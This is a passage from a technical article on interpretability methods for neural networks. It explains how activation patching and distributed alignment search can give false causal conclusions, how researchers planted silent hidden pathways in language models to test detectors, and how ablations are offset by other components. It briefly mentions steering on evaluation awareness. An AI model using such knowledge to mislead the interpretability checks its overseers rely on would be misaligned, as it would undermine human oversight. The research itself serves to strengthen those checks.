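The classifier still doesn't use hands, and painting out the hand leaves the score at 3. A researcher takes a picture of a phone in a hand, with state (1, 1, 0), and patches its state along (0, 1, 1)/√2 from a picture of a phone alone, with state (1, −1, 0). The patched state is (1, 0, −1), which scores −3. The classifier no longer outputs "phone", and the researcher wrongly concludes that it uses the hand.

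### Learning which direction to patch

Few people would pick such a direction by hand, but an automatic search can find it. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), starts from a simple algorithm that the network might be following. It then looks for an *alignment*, which matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's state. For a single yes/no variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, the search works as follows:

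1. Take pairs of inputs with different values of the variable, and work out what the algorithm would answer for the target if it had the source's value.
2. Patch the target's state along a direction v, and run the remaining layers.
3. Adjust v to make the expected answer more probable, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

The usual training objective is to minimize the average of

−log P(expected answer | patched state).

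The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the expected answer. The objective doesn't require the patched state to resemble one that a real input would produce, or the effect to come from the pathway the network normally uses.

The risk grows if the search can use curved maps instead of straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network. One condition is that different inputs lead to different internal states. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can then recover the input from the state, compute the desired answer, and choose a state that produces it. In experiments, such maps reached nearly perfect accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights. They also worked on new examples, so testing on those doesn't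 solve the problem. Restricting the map to straight directions makes sense if the network encodes its concepts that way, but the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 shows that this restriction isn't enough.

### How often does this happen in a real model?

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In one of their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, and the last words are "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". To do this, it uses information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention layers pass this information on and that the MLP in the same part of the network contributes little. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately.)

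This MLP is a likely place for a false result because it computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its internal state cannot affect anything later. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's state and one in the model's main state, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A result above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

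| What is copied from the source | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the main state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole main state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

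In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the model's original preference. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the main state, the effect hardly depended on the disconnected part, which they defined there as the part that three important attention heads don't read.

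Several developers of DAS disputed these conclusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard changing 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a patch can halve a preference without changing any answer, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the preference is still a lot for one component, because three such components could together reverse the answer. Makelov and colleagues also reported false directions for recalled facts, but they trained each of these on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply insert the desired answer.

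Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject the genuine third component in the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 only to 1.8. But if we rescale the remainder to length 1, as patching normally requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, where the output depends on only one combination of the components. The test is more informative in GPT-2 because the later layers receive 768 numbers from the MLP.

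The two groups also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues consider a direction's ability to change the output a real fact about the network, even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. That is reasonable if the aim is to control the network. But the whole-state patch is better evidence of whether this MLP normally passes on the order of the names, and it suggests that the MLP doesn't.

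### States that real inputs never produce

In both invented examples, the patch creates a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is common in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r around zero. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. In real networks, Grant, Han and colleagues found states shifted from the natural ones after patching along average differences, after replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and after DAS.

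Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give an example of a network with three hidden units that outputs "A" if their total activity is positive. Real A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and real B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B states to two B states makes the network output "A" both times. One shifted state activates unit 1, as a real A input might, but the other activates only unit 3, which no real input activates.

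Many steering experiments, including some on evaluation awareness, use directions built from average differences. Even if a random control direction has no effect, the chosen direction may still work through a hidden pathway.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state towards the average of real states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when patched states are closer to natural ones.

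### Planting the pathways on purpose

Methods for detecting hidden pathways are hard to test on ordinary models, because nobody knows which successful interventions work through one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

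Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x for any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and can change the answer. The researchers planted 24 such units at a time, half of them designed to favour the answer an experimenter would expect.

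They then ran about 1.4 million interventions with the pathways switched on and off. If an intervention produced the expected answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a *wrong-mechanism success*.

Measuring how far the patched state lies from natural ones failed to detect these cases. On the gender task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the state can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often requires a larger one.

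### Clamping later activity

Their own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLPs, it records the range of activity in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the patched run but forces every neuron to stay within its range. The score is

(margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin,

where the margin is the model's preference for the answer it gave after the patch, and negative scores count as zero. A high score means that the answer depended on unusual activity. In the phone example, d is always zero in ordinary runs. Clamping it to zero returns the score from −3 to 3 and exposes the false result.

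The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. This is partly a result of the setup, because the researchers defined the right answer by switching off the pathway, and clamping a new unit to zero does almost the same thing.

A harder version spread the pathway's effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each neuron within its usual range. Suppose two neurons each vary between −1 and 1 but always have the same sign in ordinary runs. The combination (1, −1) is unnatural, but clamping each neuron separately leaves it unchanged. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the whole pattern of activity closer to natural patterns before clamping raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but on the gender task it reached only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2.

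### What DAS did with the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, it often relied on the planted pathways. The table, which excludes the harder version, gives the share of DAS's successes in which those pathways supplied more than half of the margin.

| Model | Gender | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
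| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81 to 100% of the successes therefore came mainly from pathways that no prompt in the experiment activates. With the harder pathways, the share was 6 to 25%. When the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that seemed to carry the real signal, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of the gender task's examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

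On the gender task in GPT-2, almost all of DAS's successes relied on the planted pathways. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS couldn't use the real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

These experiments show that DAS will use a convenient hidden pathway, but they don't show that ordinary models contain one. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models. For standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. In Pythia-6.9B, they blocked DAS's original direction and the direction of greatest variation. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This supports Wu and colleagues' view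 that real signals can be spread over many directions.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 32% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement and 14% on the gender task showed the warning sign under the same restriction. Liu and Chen call these candidates rather than confirmed cases, since nobody knows the true mechanism and clamping can itself disturb the network. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes with out-of-range activity, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range. The low rates elsewhere therefore give little information about hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range.

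### When a part has more effect than the whole

A patch along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state does, as in GPT-2's main state (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a larger effect doesn't justify concluding that the direction isolates the concept especially well.

Let Δ be the difference between the source's state and the target's, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, meaning that we treat the later layers as linear, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

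e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

Copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to exactly w·Δ, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number.

The tiny network is exactly linear, so the rule holds there without approximation. When the source is 5 and the target is 1, the effects are:

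| Direction | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

The largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

which is 8.3 here, more than twice the effect of changing the input itself. That direction doesn't isolate x better than the third component does. It has a larger effect because it leaves out changes that would push the output back. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a more probable answer, so it tends to favour such directions.

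Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models. They first patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could exceed it. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they started from the same initial directions but trained DAS to match the whole-state effect, the result was typically within 3% of it, so the excess came mainly from the original training objective.

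The same happened inside six smaller models, where DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In a film review containing the word "cherished", for example, copying the whole state of that word at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the effect of changing the review, while the learned direction produced 86%. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers kept the model's later attention patterns fixed, so it worked mainly by changing which words the model attended to.

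They recommend a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same location, alone or together with one other location in the same layer, whichever contributes more.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this amount. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

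They also suggest repeating the patch with fixed attention patterns. The check needs at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs.

The third step catches the false result in the phone classifier, because copying the whole state from the picture without a hand leaves the score at 3. It would also reject the direction in GPT-2's MLP. But the step compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss a wrong mechanism. In the tiny network, the misleading direction and the whole state both change the output by 4, so their ratio is 1 and the direction passes.

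### Ablations that other components make up for

Interventions can also miss a dependence. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), researchers replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with the layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the original answer than before. Across a large set of factual prompts, removing a layer usually reduced the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. The model had been trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a method that could teach the other parts to fill in.

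Deleting a component can change the output by less than the component contributes for at least two reasons, which have different implications for use. In one case, the network has a backup copy of the signal, so deleting either copy alone changes nothing. In the other, a later component always opposes the deleted one. Suppose component A adds 10 to the score and component B subtracts 60% of whatever A adds, for a total of 4. Deleting A removes its 10 points and also B's subtraction of 6, so the score drops by only 4. B follows the same rule as before, even though it seems to compensate for the deletion. Here the ablation correctly measures A's net effect and understates only its direct contribution.

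To distinguish the two, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each model that strongly affected the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of the core's signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat at first and then rise. A component that always opposes the core should follow a straight line,

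E(λ) = own contribution + γλ,

with a negative γ. The researchers call such a component a *counterweight*.

The researchers selected 81 later components for their links to words about truth, and 68 of these followed a line with a clear slope. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed on the core's signal. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and the predictions for ½ and −½ were typically off by at most 9% of each component's range. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 points to supporting it by 3.9 as they gradually reversed the core's signal. The core neurons were clearly important, but giving them the opposite signal reduced the models' preference for the right verdict by only 53 to 57%, so on average the models still favoured it. Counterweights explain part of this resistance, and other components that recognize true statements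 independently may explain some of the rest.

The straight lines suggest that much apparent self-repair is opposition that was there from the start. But the evidence comes mostly from one task, and the lines hold only between λ = 1 and −1. The 52 counterweights may not be typical either, because the researchers chose components with readable links to truth.

The same scale shows why setting a neuron to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the false version, which makes 2 the neutral value. Setting the activity to 0 goes past the value for the false statement, so it sends an exaggerated "false" signal whether the statement is true or false.

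When a model has a genuine backup, researchers have to remove all the copies at once, as Sharma and colleagues did in one of their grammar networks. That is difficult if they haven't found every copy, as with the mouse's cheese-tracking channels.
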